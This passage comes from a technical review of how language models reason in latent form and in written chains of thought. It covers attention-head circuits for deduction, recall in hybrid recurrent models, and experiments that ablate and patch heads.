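*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes experiments in which models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o were trained on made-up facts. The models could combine a made-up fact, such as Kevin's favourite programming language, with a real fact they already knew, but they failed to combine two made-up facts. The successes are strong evidence of latent reasoning, because the training text could not have contained the combined answer. The failures are harder to interpret, because models may store facts from brief additional training differently from facts that appear repeatedly in ordinary training.

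### Deductions from facts in the prompt

When the prompt contains all the facts, attention heads can do much more of the work. Hong and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*, gave models problems like this one:

- Two rules: C is true if A or B is true, and E is true if D is true.
- Three facts: A and D are true, but B is false.
- A question: is C true or false?

After a few worked examples, the models write a short proof that begins with the relevant fact, "A is true". To produce even the first token, "A", a model has to find the rule about C, look up the facts about A and B, and choose the one that is true. Hong and colleagues studied the forward pass that produces this token. They compared it with the pass for a prompt that asks about E, where the proof should begin with "D", and patched the output of individual attention heads from one pass into the other.

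They found four families of heads, which work in sequence. The table describes a typical head of each kind in Gemma-2-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters. The attention shares are averages, and the last three leave out attention to the worked examples.

| Head | Layer | What it mostly attends to | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | 19 | The conclusion of the rule in question (over 85%) | Stores information about the rule at the "C" in the question |
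| Rule-moving | 23 | The "C" in the question (about 50%) | Carries that information to the colon where the answer begins |
| Fact-processing | 26 | The sentence with the relevant fact (about 60%) | Retrieves the fact |
| Decision | 30 | The correct variable, "A" (about 80%) | Selects the first token of the proof |

Besides examining attention weights, Hong and colleagues patched queries and keys separately to test predictions about what the heads do. For the rule-locating head, changing the variable in the question should change the head's query, while swapping the order of the rules should change which keys that query matches. The rule-moving head's values depended on the question, but its queries and keys hardly did, so it copies whatever another head has stored at a fixed position.

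For most MLP layers, patching had an effect below 0.1 on a scale where values near 1 indicate a strong effect. The first MLP layer was an exception, as it was in GPT-2 small's circuit for picking out "Mary". The other MLP layers may still contribute, because patching detects only computation that depends on which variable the question asks about. But the model did not have to retrieve any facts from its weights, and a chain of attention heads performed most of the selection of the right rule and fact.

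This is good evidence for a short latent deduction, though the models were not reliable. On problems with "or", Gemma-2-9B wrote a correct proof about 83 per cent of the time and Mistral-7B about 70 per cent. Gemma-2-27B reached 86 per cent on a version that also included "and". All three models had the same four families of heads, but the largest also had heads that responded to the logical operator, and its steps overlapped more. Three-layer models trained only on these problems were almost always right without dividing the work into such distinct steps, so the task does not require them.

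*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) extended this research to 11 rules of logic and to problems with two dependent steps. A typical prompt states that A is true and B is false, defines C as "not A or not B", and asks for C. The models had to give the truth value immediately. Removing information about the facts did the most damage in early layers, about the logical expression in middle layers, and about the question in late layers.

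This order stayed the same when the expression came before the facts in the prompt, so it does not simply follow the order of the text. The tokens at the end of each part accumulated information about that part, such as the truth value at the end of a fact. In the middle layers, the model looked up the value of each variable in the expression from the facts. Some heads specialised in this lookup, while others marked the boundaries between parts or moved information within them.

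The same pattern appeared in four models from the Qwen3, Llama and Mistral families, but the evidence is strongest for Qwen3. The researchers analysed only pairs of prompts with opposite answers where the model answered both correctly. When the facts came first, Qwen3-8B answered both correctly in 75.4 per cent of pairs, Llama-3.1-8B in 38.4 per cent and Mistral-7B in 35.1 per cent. Random guessing would get both right 25 per cent of the time, so lucky guesses could make up a sizeable part of the Llama and Mistral samples.

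### Shortcuts and early guesses

Models answer many multi-hop questions correctly without combining facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "United States" because her name often appears near that phrase in its training data, or because the United States is a common answer to questions about countries.

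Yang and colleagues removed questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training. Among questions where a model knew both facts, the best models combined them about 80 per cent of the time when the bridge entity was a country, but 5 per cent of the time when it was a year. The average score on two-hop questions therefore depends heavily on which kinds of facts the test includes.

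Pan and colleagues report that removing shortcuts can cut a model's performance to nearly a third. They also report that models tend to form an internal representation of the bridge entity when they combine facts, but not when they use a direct association. Researchers who edit models' knowledge have found neurons that link the first entity directly to the last. These links can keep producing the old answer after an edit to the intermediate fact.

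Shortcuts can also come from the wording of a problem. Lin and colleagues (2025, discussed by Pan and colleagues) found that models doing arithmetic without written steps often ignored the order of the numbers. A model might treat "3 minus 7" like "7 minus 3", an error that goes unnoticed if the larger number always comes first in training. Accuracy collapsed when the researchers shuffled the order of the statements.

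Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) challenge the view that models resolve these chains one hop at a time. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, they studied questions of up to four hops in GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B. They copied internal vectors into a separate prompt and let the model continue it, to see which entities the vectors contained. On two-hop questions, the bridge entity appeared before the answer, as expected. But on four-hop questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, the final answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average (at the last token), earlier than the first bridge entity, which became readable at layer 5.6 (at the subject's name).

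Liu and colleagues propose that early MLP layers recall many related facts at once, and deeper attention layers then select the relevant ones. In their account, an early trace of the answer acts like an intuition favouring one candidate. This effect was stronger in the weaker model and on longer questions. The readings from early layers are noisy, although the four-hop result remained after the team's filtering. An answer that appears before its bridge entity might also come from a shortcut, since the test did not exclude questions whose starting entity and answer occur together in training text. The results are a good reason not to assume that the model reached every correct four-hop answer through four sequential steps.

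### How far current models get

By 2026, frontier models could answer many questions that the models in these older experiments could not. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) built a test from facts such as atomic numbers, ages at death and award winners. One question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Greenblatt tried to choose facts without direct associations and designed the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5 per cent.

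| Model | Two-hop accuracy | Three-hop accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models were at or near chance on four hops. Progress was uneven, with Claude Opus 4 doing better than the newer Opus 4.5. The Gemini figures are less certain because Greenblatt could not turn off Gemini's reasoning mode and had to count as wrong any response that showed written reasoning.

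The scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 include the benefit of filler tokens, here the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. Without them, Gemini's two-hop accuracy fell from 60 to 46 per cent and its three-hop accuracy from 34 to 18 per cent. The filler gives the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, perhaps allowing it to retrieve the same fact in several ways. It contains no intermediate results and does not add layers for the computation to pass through in sequence.

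Greenblatt also found that adding a dependent step lowers accuracy much more than adding another fact. Claude Opus 4.5 added two remembered numbers, such as someone's age at death and the number of plays Shakespeare wrote, with 85.7 per cent accuracy. When it had to use a similar sum as an atomic number and name the element, its accuracy was 7.3 per cent. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 89 and 36 per cent.

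*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) compared how well 15 open models, with reasoning turned off, followed chains of facts from memory and from the prompt. It tested only chains in which the model knew every fact. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models answered 37 to 64 per cent of two-hop questions from memory, and at most 12 per cent of questions with four or more hops. When the prompt stated the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 irrelevant chains, the same models answered every two-hop question and at least 94 per cent of three-hop questions. Kimi answered 81 per cent at four hops and 29 per cent at six.

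Late second hops may explain why putting facts in the prompt helps so much. A model can use a fact from its weights only at the layers that store it, whereas attention heads in many layers can read a fact in the prompt. A model that finds the bridge entity late may therefore still have enough layers left to look up the next fact if it is in the prompt.

Models sometimes fail to follow a chain even when the prompt contains the facts. Detkov and colleagues also gave the models lists of links among 50 to 60 points. The same three models could name a direct neighbour of a given point at least 99 per cent of the time, but a point exactly two links away only 9 to 40 per cent of the time. Each point had about three neighbours on average, so the models had to handle several branches and exclude points that were also direct neighbours. Larger models can also fail on simple chains. In *Physics of Language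 Models* (2026), even 8-billion-parameter models stayed near chance on an easy two-hop test.

GPT-6 Astra does much better than these models. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that Astra, without writing out any reasoning, scored 100 per cent on 1,000 lookup questions of up to ten hops, compared with 63 per cent for GPT-5.5. Astra also often succeeds on questions that chain four or five remembered facts, where GPT-5.6 Sol mostly fails. The scores from January 2026 therefore no longer reflect what the best current models can do.

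Astra, however, is a looped transformer. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, OpenAI has probably limited the number of loops so that the chain of layers is not much longer than in existing models. Looping may also help because a bridge entity found late in one loop can return to the layers that store the next fact, much as it does in back-patching. Nobody has yet shown that this explains Astra's scores. Either way, the scores do not show what an ordinary transformer can do when each layer runs only once.

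## Separating attention's share from the other layers

Every layer of an ordinary transformer has attention heads. Experiments on such a model can show that a head retrieved "Mary", but not whether a different mechanism could have done so equally well. To find out, researchers have compared architectures by training transformers with some parts frozen, removing attention from hybrid models (which combine it with recurrent layers), and building reasoning models with little or no attention.

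### Transformers with random attention

In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers with some weights frozen at their random starting values. In Frozen-QK, the query and key matrices stay random and everything else learns. In Frozen-MLP, the MLP layers stay random. A third version, MixiT, replaces the attention weights with fixed random numbers that are the same for every input. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

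| Task | Standard | Frozen-MLP | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applying the induction rule several times | 99.99 | 99.89 | 96.73 | 48.58 |
| Finding the value paired with a key, among up to 30 pairs | 100 | 100 | 97.01 | 11.24 |
| Memorising random pairs | 100 | 19 | 69 | 67 |

Induction heads formed even with random query and key matrices. This is possible because the vectors entering those matrices still change during training. The embeddings and earlier layers can learn to write information in whatever directions the random matrices match, so the attention weights still depend on the input and improve.

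Frozen-QK also came much closer than MixiT to the standard model at modelling language. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token, was about 12 per cent higher than the standard model's on educational web text and 34 per cent higher on Wikipedia. MixiT's perplexity was more than two and a half times the standard model's on both.

Learning the query and key matrices is therefore less important than it seems, but these retrieval tasks do require input-dependent attention. MixiT lacks it, yet matched the standard model at adding ten-digit numbers, checking whether brackets balance and classifying reviews, so success at a task that sounds like reasoning does not show that a model needs input-dependent attention.

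The results do not show that attention is enough by itself. Random MLP layers still transform the information at each position, and Frozen-MLP was much worse at memorising than the standard model. It had only half as many trainable parameters, but it also stored less in each one (1.13 bits compared with 2.98). MixiT's failure shows only that a model needs some way to select information by content, and recurrent layers might also provide one.

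### What fits in a fixed-size memory

An attention layer keeps a key and a value for every token, so its memory grows with the text. A recurrent layer compresses the text into a memory of fixed size. In a simple modern version called linear attention, the layer multiplies each token's value by its key and adds the result to the memory. To read the memory, the layer multiplies it by a later token's query.

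Suppose a layer stores the number 5 under the key (1, 0) and 7 under the key (0, 1). The memory is

5 × (1, 0) + 7 × (0, 1) = (5, 7)

and the query (1, 0) correctly returns 5. Storing 10 under a third key, (0.6, 0.8), changes the memory to (11, 15), and the same query now returns 11. An attention head could avoid this error by keeping the three items separate and giving the first nearly all the weight.

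Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, reduces the interference by storing only a correction. In the example, the memory (5, 7) already returns 8.6 for the third key, so the layer adds 1.4 under that key instead of 10. The first query then returns 5.84, which is closer to 5 but still wrong. (The real layer also lets old contents decay and adjusts how strongly it writes.)

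Most hybrids use recurrent layers to save memory and computing time, and keep a few attention layers for recall. The models in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), for example, consist mostly of MLP layers and recurrent Mamba-2 layers, with a few attention layers.

### Removing attention from hybrids

Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, tested three hybrid models (two RecurrentGemma models and Jamba-Mini-1.6) on finding a sentence hidden in up to 4,096 tokens of irrelevant text. When they set the output of every attention head to zero, accuracy fell to 0 per cent in all three. Repeating the text and the question, which can help recurrent models, did not restore it. But keeping just the 15 per cent of heads with the most concentrated attention preserved near-perfect retrieval.

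Removing all but 5 of the 32 heads in each of Jamba's attention layers lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, by 6 points. Removing all the heads lowered it by about 42 points, but lowered the score on GLUE, a set of simpler language tasks, by only 6.6. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses attention heads to fetch the letter of the option it has marked as correct. A model without such heads might identify the right option but fail to give its letter, so the large loss on MMLU doesn't necessarily mean that attention does most of the reasoning.

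Michalak and Abreu conclude that retrieval in these hybrids depends only on attention. Their experiment supports this for the models as trained, but setting outputs to zero also disturbs every later layer, as they acknowledge. The experiment also cannot show what the recurrent layers would have learned without attention.

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, avoided much of this disturbance by swapping memories between two texts. Each text contained a small dictionary and an instruction to answer only in a certain language. They gave Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B the attention layers' stored keys and values from the first text and the recurrent memory from the second. In at least 99 per cent of cases, the models answered with the dictionary entry from the first text in the language specified in the second.

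With only the attention memory of an instruction to answer in French, the models could identify French as the requested language but still answered in English. With only the recurrent memory, they followed the instruction but could not retrieve exact items. For example, after a list of words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", they tended to report that the list had included "sleep" when it had not.

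An instruction that shapes every later sentence resembles a goal more than a dictionary entry does. In these hybrids, a researcher who looked only at attention heads could find where the model reads the instruction but miss what makes the model follow it. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) reports a related division in Qwen3.5, where removing attention did more damage than removing the recurrent layers on questions that require retrieval, and less damage on predicting ordinary text.

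### Alice, the ball and the garden

*The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) investigates which layers answer two-hop questions in hybrids and ordinary transformers. For example, if the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, a model asked where the ball is has to find "Alice", which the question does not mention, and then use it as a key to retrieve "garden".

The researchers use two stories. In the first, the ball belongs to Alice, and Alice is in the office (row 14). The second asks about a pen. In that story, the pen is in the bedroom, Alice is in the garden, Bob is in the kitchen (row 14) and Carol is in the hall. The researchers copy the residual stream at the last token of the first story into the same layer of the second, then let the model finish. They infer what the copied state contained from which place gains probability.

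| Place that gains | What the copied state contained |
|---|---|
| Office | The finished answer from the first story |
| Garden | The key, "Alice", which the model then looks up in the second story |
| Kitchen | A pointer to row 14 |
| Hall | None of these, so it serves as a baseline |

Copying the state at each layer in turn shows where the answer replaces the lookup key. States copied from before that point make the model look up Alice in the second story and favour "garden". By later layers the model has already done the lookup in the first story, so copying the state makes it favour "office". The main version of the test used arbitrary codes and numbers instead of names and places, so the model could not rely on associations from its training text.

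In Nemotron-H, an NVIDIA hybrid with 8 billion parameters, the key had its largest effect just before the last attention layer. The copied state multiplied the odds of the key's answer relative to the baseline by about 3, and the odds of the row pointer's answer by about 1.4. The last attention layer removed the key's effect. A probe could still read the key from the residual stream afterwards, but the remaining layers no longer used it to find an answer.

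In all twelve models, the key's effect peaked just before the layer that did most to turn it into an answer, and that layer always contained attention. Seven of the models have attention in every layer, so for them this is weak evidence about attention's share. The other five are hybrids that interleave attention layers with recurrent layers. In Nemotron-H, only four of the 28 layers that move information between tokens use attention, but those four accounted for 95 per cent of the conversion from key to answer. In the version with people, objects and places, their share was 86 per cent. On the main test, recurrent layers accounted for no more than an eighth of the conversion in any of the five hybrids.

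The experiment cannot detect any contribution from MLP layers to the conversion. An MLP layer processes each position separately, so copying a state just before the layer gives the same result as copying it just after. The 95 per cent is therefore attention's share of the lookup among layers that connect positions, not its share of all the computation behind the answer.

Further interventions confirmed that attention heads do the lookup. In Nemotron-H, changing the outputs of eight heads in the last attention layer reproduced nearly all the key's effect, and holding all the heads in that layer at their original outputs removed that effect. The recurrent layers helped deliver the key. When Kale and colleagues replaced the outputs of certain recurrent layers with outputs from a run where the key was "Bob", the lookup shifted partly from Alice's place to Bob's.

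Recurrent layers can also do some retrieval. Kale and colleagues changed the memories of the recurrent layers that follow the last attention layer to place Alice in the kitchen and Bob in the garden, while the rest of the model still processed the original story. In Nemotron-H, this raised the odds of "kitchen" relative to "garden" in all 200 stories, by a factor of 2.7 on average. Moving the facts to different rows showed that the layers retrieved the place by its link to Alice, not by its position.

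"Garden" usually remained the top answer because attention had already given it a large lead. When the researchers left out the last attention layer's update, the share of stories in which the altered memory changed the top answer rose by 22 percentage points. But only four of the seven hybrids they tested used recurrent memory in this way. One of the four was a smaller version of a model that did not, so architecture alone does not determine whether a model uses its memory this way. Nemotron-H also stopped doing so when the researchers replaced the places with numbers.

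### Sixty-four models trained from scratch

The hybrids in these experiments differ in their training as well as their layers. *Physics of Language Models* makes a fairer comparison between transformers and three kinds of linear model, which replace attention entirely with recurrent layers. It reports 64 training runs on the same collection of text, with models of 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters trained on 1 or 2 trillion tokens.

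Half the comparison concerns Canon layers, which add a weighted sum of the current token's vector and the three before it:

new hₜ = hₜ + w₀hₜ + w₁hₜ₋₁ + w₂hₜ₋₂ + w₃hₜ₋₃

The weights w are learned separately for each entry of the vector but do not depend on the text. With Canon layers, the 8-billion-parameter transformer reached the same MMLU score with about 30 per cent fewer training tokens. Canon layers also let the simplest linear model match Gated DeltaNet on standard benchmarks. An operation that needs much less computation than attention can therefore pass information between neighbouring tokens, as the previous-token head in an induction circuit does.

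On standard benchmarks, the linear models matched or beat the transformers. At 8 billion parameters, Gated DeltaNet with Canon layers scored 64.0 on MMLU, compared with 62.4 for the transformer with Canon layers. The results were very different on a simple retrieval test, in which the prompt contains five people's birth years mixed with unrelated text and the model must give the first person's year. The table gives accuracy on this test for the 8-billion-parameter models.

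| Unrelated tokens | Transformers | Linear models |
|---|---|---|
| None | At least 99.1% | At least 99.1% |
| 500 | At least 99.5% | 94.9–98.2% |
| 2,000 | Over 97% | At most 68.2% |
| 4,000 | 94.6% with Canon layers | At most 50.2% |

Smaller linear models did worse, scoring as low as 72.5 per cent at 500 tokens. The question comes last, so a recurrent layer has to learn to preserve the five names and years while other text passes through its memory, whereas an attention layer keeps every token. Lack of space is an unlikely explanation, because each recurrent layer in the largest models can hold about a million numbers, far more than these facts require. Linear models improved with size, which suggests that they can learn to preserve the facts, but slowly.

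In a harder test, the prompt contains three birth years, sentences such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and a question about Bob's year. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3 per cent, and nearly every model scored within 5 points of that. The 8-billion-parameter transformers scored about 50 per cent, but they lost most of their advantage when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text. Several hybrid designs also failed to solve the problem.

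Attention in every layer is therefore not enough for even a short latent deduction. But the result does not set a minimum model size. Nemotron-H, also with 8 billion parameters, chose the right answer in about 84 per cent of Kale and colleagues' two-hop problems, which contained 17 facts. Its prompts included an instruction to follow the links and three solved one-step examples, and it was trained differently. Much larger transformers can answer every two-hop question of this general kind when the facts are in the prompt.

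### Reasoning models with little or no attention

A model without attention can write long mathematical solutions despite poor retrieval. *Scaling Reasoning without Attention* (Zhao, Wu and Kong, 2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that does so using Mamba-2 layers. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, it solved 35.2 per cent of the problems on average. Google's Gemma 3 transformer with 27 billion parameters solved 32.6 per cent, and the best 7-billion-parameter transformer in the comparison solved 19.2 per cent. On the 2025 competition, the attention-free model scored 24.6 per cent and Gemma 3 scored 24.0 per cent.

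These scores show that a language model can do multi-step mathematics without attention. Attention may still have contributed to how the model learned, because its training data included about 1.9 million solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, which are both transformers. Without a final stage of training on specially constructed problems, the model scored only 11.7 per cent on the 2024 competition, so its lead over other models may reflect its training more than its architecture.

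*Scaling Linear Attention with Sparse State Expansion* (2025) controls for this by training a transformer and a hybrid in the same way. The 2-billion-parameter hybrid scored 64.5 per cent on AIME 2024 and 50.2 per cent on AIME 2025, and the transformer's scores were similar. *M1* (2025) describes another small hybrid that is about as good at mathematics as the best reasoning models of its size.

Researchers can even remove most of the attention after a model has learned to reason. In *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026) replaced 27 of the 36 attention layers in two reasoning models with Gated DeltaNet layers. They first trained the new layers to imitate the old ones, then trained the whole hybrid to match the original model's predictions on a fixed collection of text. Most earlier conversions stopped after these steps, and their models often repeated themselves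 when writing long solutions, because each mistake entered the recurrent memory and affected everything after it.

Raje and colleagues added a training stage in which the hybrid wrote its own solutions and learned to reproduce the original model's probabilities for each token. The hybrids then matched the originals on retrieval up to 32,000 tokens and recovered 83 and 93 per cent of the originals' mathematical performance. Three quarters of the attention layers could therefore be replaced, although the remaining nine were trained further and may have taken over some of the replaced layers' functions.

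Large models now use the same approach. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a hybrid with 550 billion parameters, is about as accurate as other leading open models of June 2026 on reasoning and agent benchmarks and generates text up to six times as fast. Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 are also hybrids.

Models can probably still reason in writing with less attention because each step mostly uses results from the last few steps. *Architecture-Aware Reinforcement Learning Makes Sliding-Window Attention Competitive in Math Reasoning* (2026) supports this with models that can attend only to a window of recent tokens. After reinforcement learning, those with larger windows performed about as well at mathematics as models with full attention, and their written solutions relied more on nearby text.

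This local style of reasoning can come at the expense of recall. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes hybrids trained on written mathematical solutions. The models improved at mathematics, but in one 9-billion-parameter model, accuracy at finding a hidden item in 256,000 tokens fell from 67.2 to 9.4 per cent. The researchers then restored the original query and key matrices in the attention layers and kept the other new weights. In a 5-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on a related test from 65.4 to 76.4 per cent, and reasoning performance stayed strong. Most of what these models had learned about mathematics must therefore have been stored outside the matrices that determine which tokens attention draws on.

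### Necessary, sufficient or convenient

Attention is necessary in practice for exact recall from a long text. Recurrent models trained with current methods do this unreliably, and hybrids rely on their attention layers for it, although no theorem prevents a recurrent layer from keeping five birth years in memory. Attention is also nearly sufficient for exact recall, since a transformer with random MLP layers retrieved perfectly in a small test by Dong and colleagues.

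Latent deduction needs more than attention, because something has to compute the key before a head can look it up. In the hybrids that Kale and colleagues studied, recurrent layers carried the key and attention did most of the second lookup. This arrangement is usual but not the only one possible, since some recurrent memories answered queries after the last attention layer.

A model does not need attention to infer a task from examples in the prompt. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) looked for function vectors, the signals that encode which task the examples illustrate, in models with about a billion parameters. In two hybrid models, which combine attention with other kinds of layers, the signals that mattered were mainly in the attention layers. But the original Mamba model, which has no attention, also used function vectors, while Mamba-2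 learned from examples apparently by some other means. Models may therefore use attention layers for a function when they have them, and other layers when they don't.

The same is true of written mathematical reasoning, at least for problems short enough that the model rarely has to recall a distant detail. Attention is also not necessary for keeping to an instruction, since Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 do this through recurrent memory. It is not necessary for planning either, since a recurrent network without attention has learned to plan in the box-pushing game Sokoban.

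## Reasoning written out as text

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture about the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The conjecture was that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. The model used algebraic number theory to find arrangements with more pairs than that would allow. OpenAI published the proof and an abridged version of the model's chain of thought. According to Smithsonian Magazine, this version was a rewritten summary, and the company did not release the original output. Mathematicians can check the proof without the original output, but they can't test which written steps the model depended on or what its attention heads did with them. Research on those questions relies on smaller models with public weights.

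A chain of thought serves as working memory. To multiply 17 by 24, a model can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68. The passes that write the answer then only have to retrieve these two results and add them. Each new token the model writes becomes input to the first layer on the next pass, and attention heads can retrieve information from any earlier token.

### Parity, one bit at a time

*Iteration Head* (Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the loop runs in a very small transformer, with two layers and one attention head in each. One task was parity, finding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The model writes the running parity after each bit, with 0 for even and 1 for odd, so for the string 1011 it should write 1, 1, 0, 1. The four bits are at positions 1 to 4, and a marker at position 5 shows where the input ends.

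When the model is about to write its third digit, the current token is its second digit, a 1 at position 7. The next digit takes four operations:

1. The first head attends to the end marker and copies its position, 5.
2. The first MLP layer works out which bit comes next: 7 − 5 + 1 = 3.
3. The second head attends to position 3 and copies the bit there, a 1.
4. The second MLP layer combines this bit with the current token. Both are 1, so the parity is now even and the model writes 0.

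The new digit becomes the current token, and the same operations produce the next one.

| Digit to write | Current token and its position | Bit to read | Value of that bit | Model writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | End marker, counted as 0 (position 5) | 5 − 5 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1 (position 6) | 6 − 5 + 1 = 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 1 (position 7) | 7 − 5 + 1 = 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 (position 8) | 8 − 5 + 1 = 4 | 1 | 1 |

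Cabannes and colleagues call this arrangement an iteration head. Models trained on strings of up to 32 bits learned it. Forcing the attention to match the ideal pattern exactly left accuracy perfect, but removing either head's focus reduced accuracy to near chance.

The heads track the position in the string but do not apply the parity rule. For strings of a given length, their attention hardly varied with the bits. A model trained only to copy strings reached 100 per cent accuracy on parity after the researchers retrained just its second MLP layer. In more general cases, the second head's value and output matrices also helped apply the rule.

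In the parity circuit, the iteration heads attend to the input bits and the end marker, and the model gets the running parity from the current token. This differs from Pan and colleagues' description of iteration heads as attending to tokens the model has already generated.

The iteration head is also only one solution. In some models with short internal vectors, an earlier head copied each bit to its neighbour, and the model then attended to every second bit. One-layer models could also learn to write correct parity digits. For strings of up to 32 bits, some small models did better without written steps, probably because they could add up all the bits at once.

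### Choosing premises and rules

Larger models must select what to write next as well as track their position in the text. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, studied this selection in five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The prompts contained facts, numbered rules and several solved examples. If F and K are known facts and Rule 2 derives E from them, a model writes a step that selects F and K, names Rule 2 and concludes E.

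The models were least confident at tokens that determined which premise to use, whether to add another premise, or which rule to apply. Most other tokens were predictable from the format or from earlier choices.

To find the heads behind each choice, Nguyen and colleagues made pairs of prompts with different correct choices. For example, they moved the content of Rule 2 to another rule's number, so that the correct choice became that number. They then patched in head outputs from the original prompt at the token just before the choice. In Llama 3.1 8B, patching 30 of the 1,024 heads, about 3 per cent, restored nearly all of the original preference when the choice was a premise or a rule, and roughly 60 to 85 per cent when it was whether to stop adding premises. Patching the same share of heads had similar effects in the other models. Patching a single head in Llama restored about 30 per cent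 of the preference for the right rule.

Earlier layers contain heads that read the relevant facts and rules from the prompt. Patching a small set of these usually had much less effect, probably because several heads read the same information.

Nguyen and colleagues also removed the main reading and choosing heads for all three decisions, again about 3 per cent of the total. On the researchers' own problems, the share of correct steps fell to nearly zero in every model, while removing the same number of random heads from the same layers did much less damage. The scores of Microsoft's phi-4 on two standard logic tests fell to 35 and 41 per cent, close to chance. The damaged models still wrote steps in the right format, but the inferences were wrong, so a well-formed derivation is poor evidence that the heads needed for the inference are working.

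The experiments give strong causal evidence that these heads help determine the next step. It is less clear whether the heads make the choice themselves. They may pass on the result of a comparison made in earlier layers, and the researchers did not study the MLP layers. Removing the heads also lowered scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU, so the heads are not used only for deduction. Some of the damage may have come from replacing the heads' outputs with zeros instead of their averages.

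### Which heads post-training adds

Developers turn a general language model into a reasoning model through post-training. In supervised training, the model learns to imitate written solutions, often from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions and is rewarded for those that reach the right answer.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, compared the circuits of a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model before and after different kinds of training. On problems from the AIME, an American school competition, the original circuit contained 56 attention heads. Supervised training added 34 heads, training on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 added 32, and reinforcement learning added only 19 or 20, depending on the training problems.

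About half of the heads that supervised training added to the circuit appeared within the first 100 training steps, and most then stayed. During reinforcement learning, heads kept entering and leaving the circuit, and the number of new heads rose and fell with the reward. The contrast was weaker in a small Llama model, where reinforcement learning added many more heads later in training.

Park and colleagues call the new heads "reasoning heads", but their evidence for the name is mixed. They found the circuits by contrasting the openings of answers, such as "Okay, so I have this problem" and "To determine the molecular". Some heads may therefore affect how a solution begins more than how the model solves the problem.

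The ablation results are inconclusive. Removing some of the reasoning heads from the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek version lowered its AIME 2024 score from 30.0 to 26.6 per cent, a difference of one problem out of 30. Removing some of these heads from the 7-billion-parameter version raised its score from 40.0 to 53.3 per cent. Removing heads identified from trivia questions reduced the smaller model's score to zero.

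Removing a few of the heads attributed to supervised training also brought scores close to zero, but this happened even in the model before that training, so these heads must already have been important. In this study, a head counts as "new" once its measured influence on the chosen prompts passes a threshold, so post-training may have changed how the model uses the head without creating its function.

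### The sentences that later reasoning returns to

A chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens, so some researchers study whole sentences rather than single tokens. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 solutions that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote for hard mathematics problems. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations with the sentence in place and 100 from the point just before it. From the second set, they kept those that began with a sentence of different meaning, and compared the final answers. Suppose 80 per cent of continuations reach the right answer with the original sentence and 30 per cent without it, and all the others give the same wrong answer. The sentence's importance is then

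0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.2) = 0.58

A sentence that makes no difference to the answers scores 0.

Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step scored higher than those that recalled facts or carried out calculations. But when the researchers stopped the model after each sentence and forced it to answer immediately, calculations changed the answer most. The calculations had scored low in the first test because an earlier plan had often made them predictable.

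In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four bits and got 20. It then wrote that it would convert the number to decimal, and this sentence sharply raised the share of continuations that reached the right answer, 19. After getting 19, the model noted the conflict with 20, rechecked its arithmetic and found that it had counted a leading zero. This looks like correction through feedback, in which the model uses its earlier text to detect an error, but Bogdan and colleagues did not test error correction directly.

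Bogdan and colleagues also found "receiver heads", which concentrate their attention on a few much earlier sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks. Sentences that got more of this attention tended to influence later sentences more, but the correlation was only 0.22. A sentence's position also affects how much attention it gets, which makes the relationship harder to interpret.

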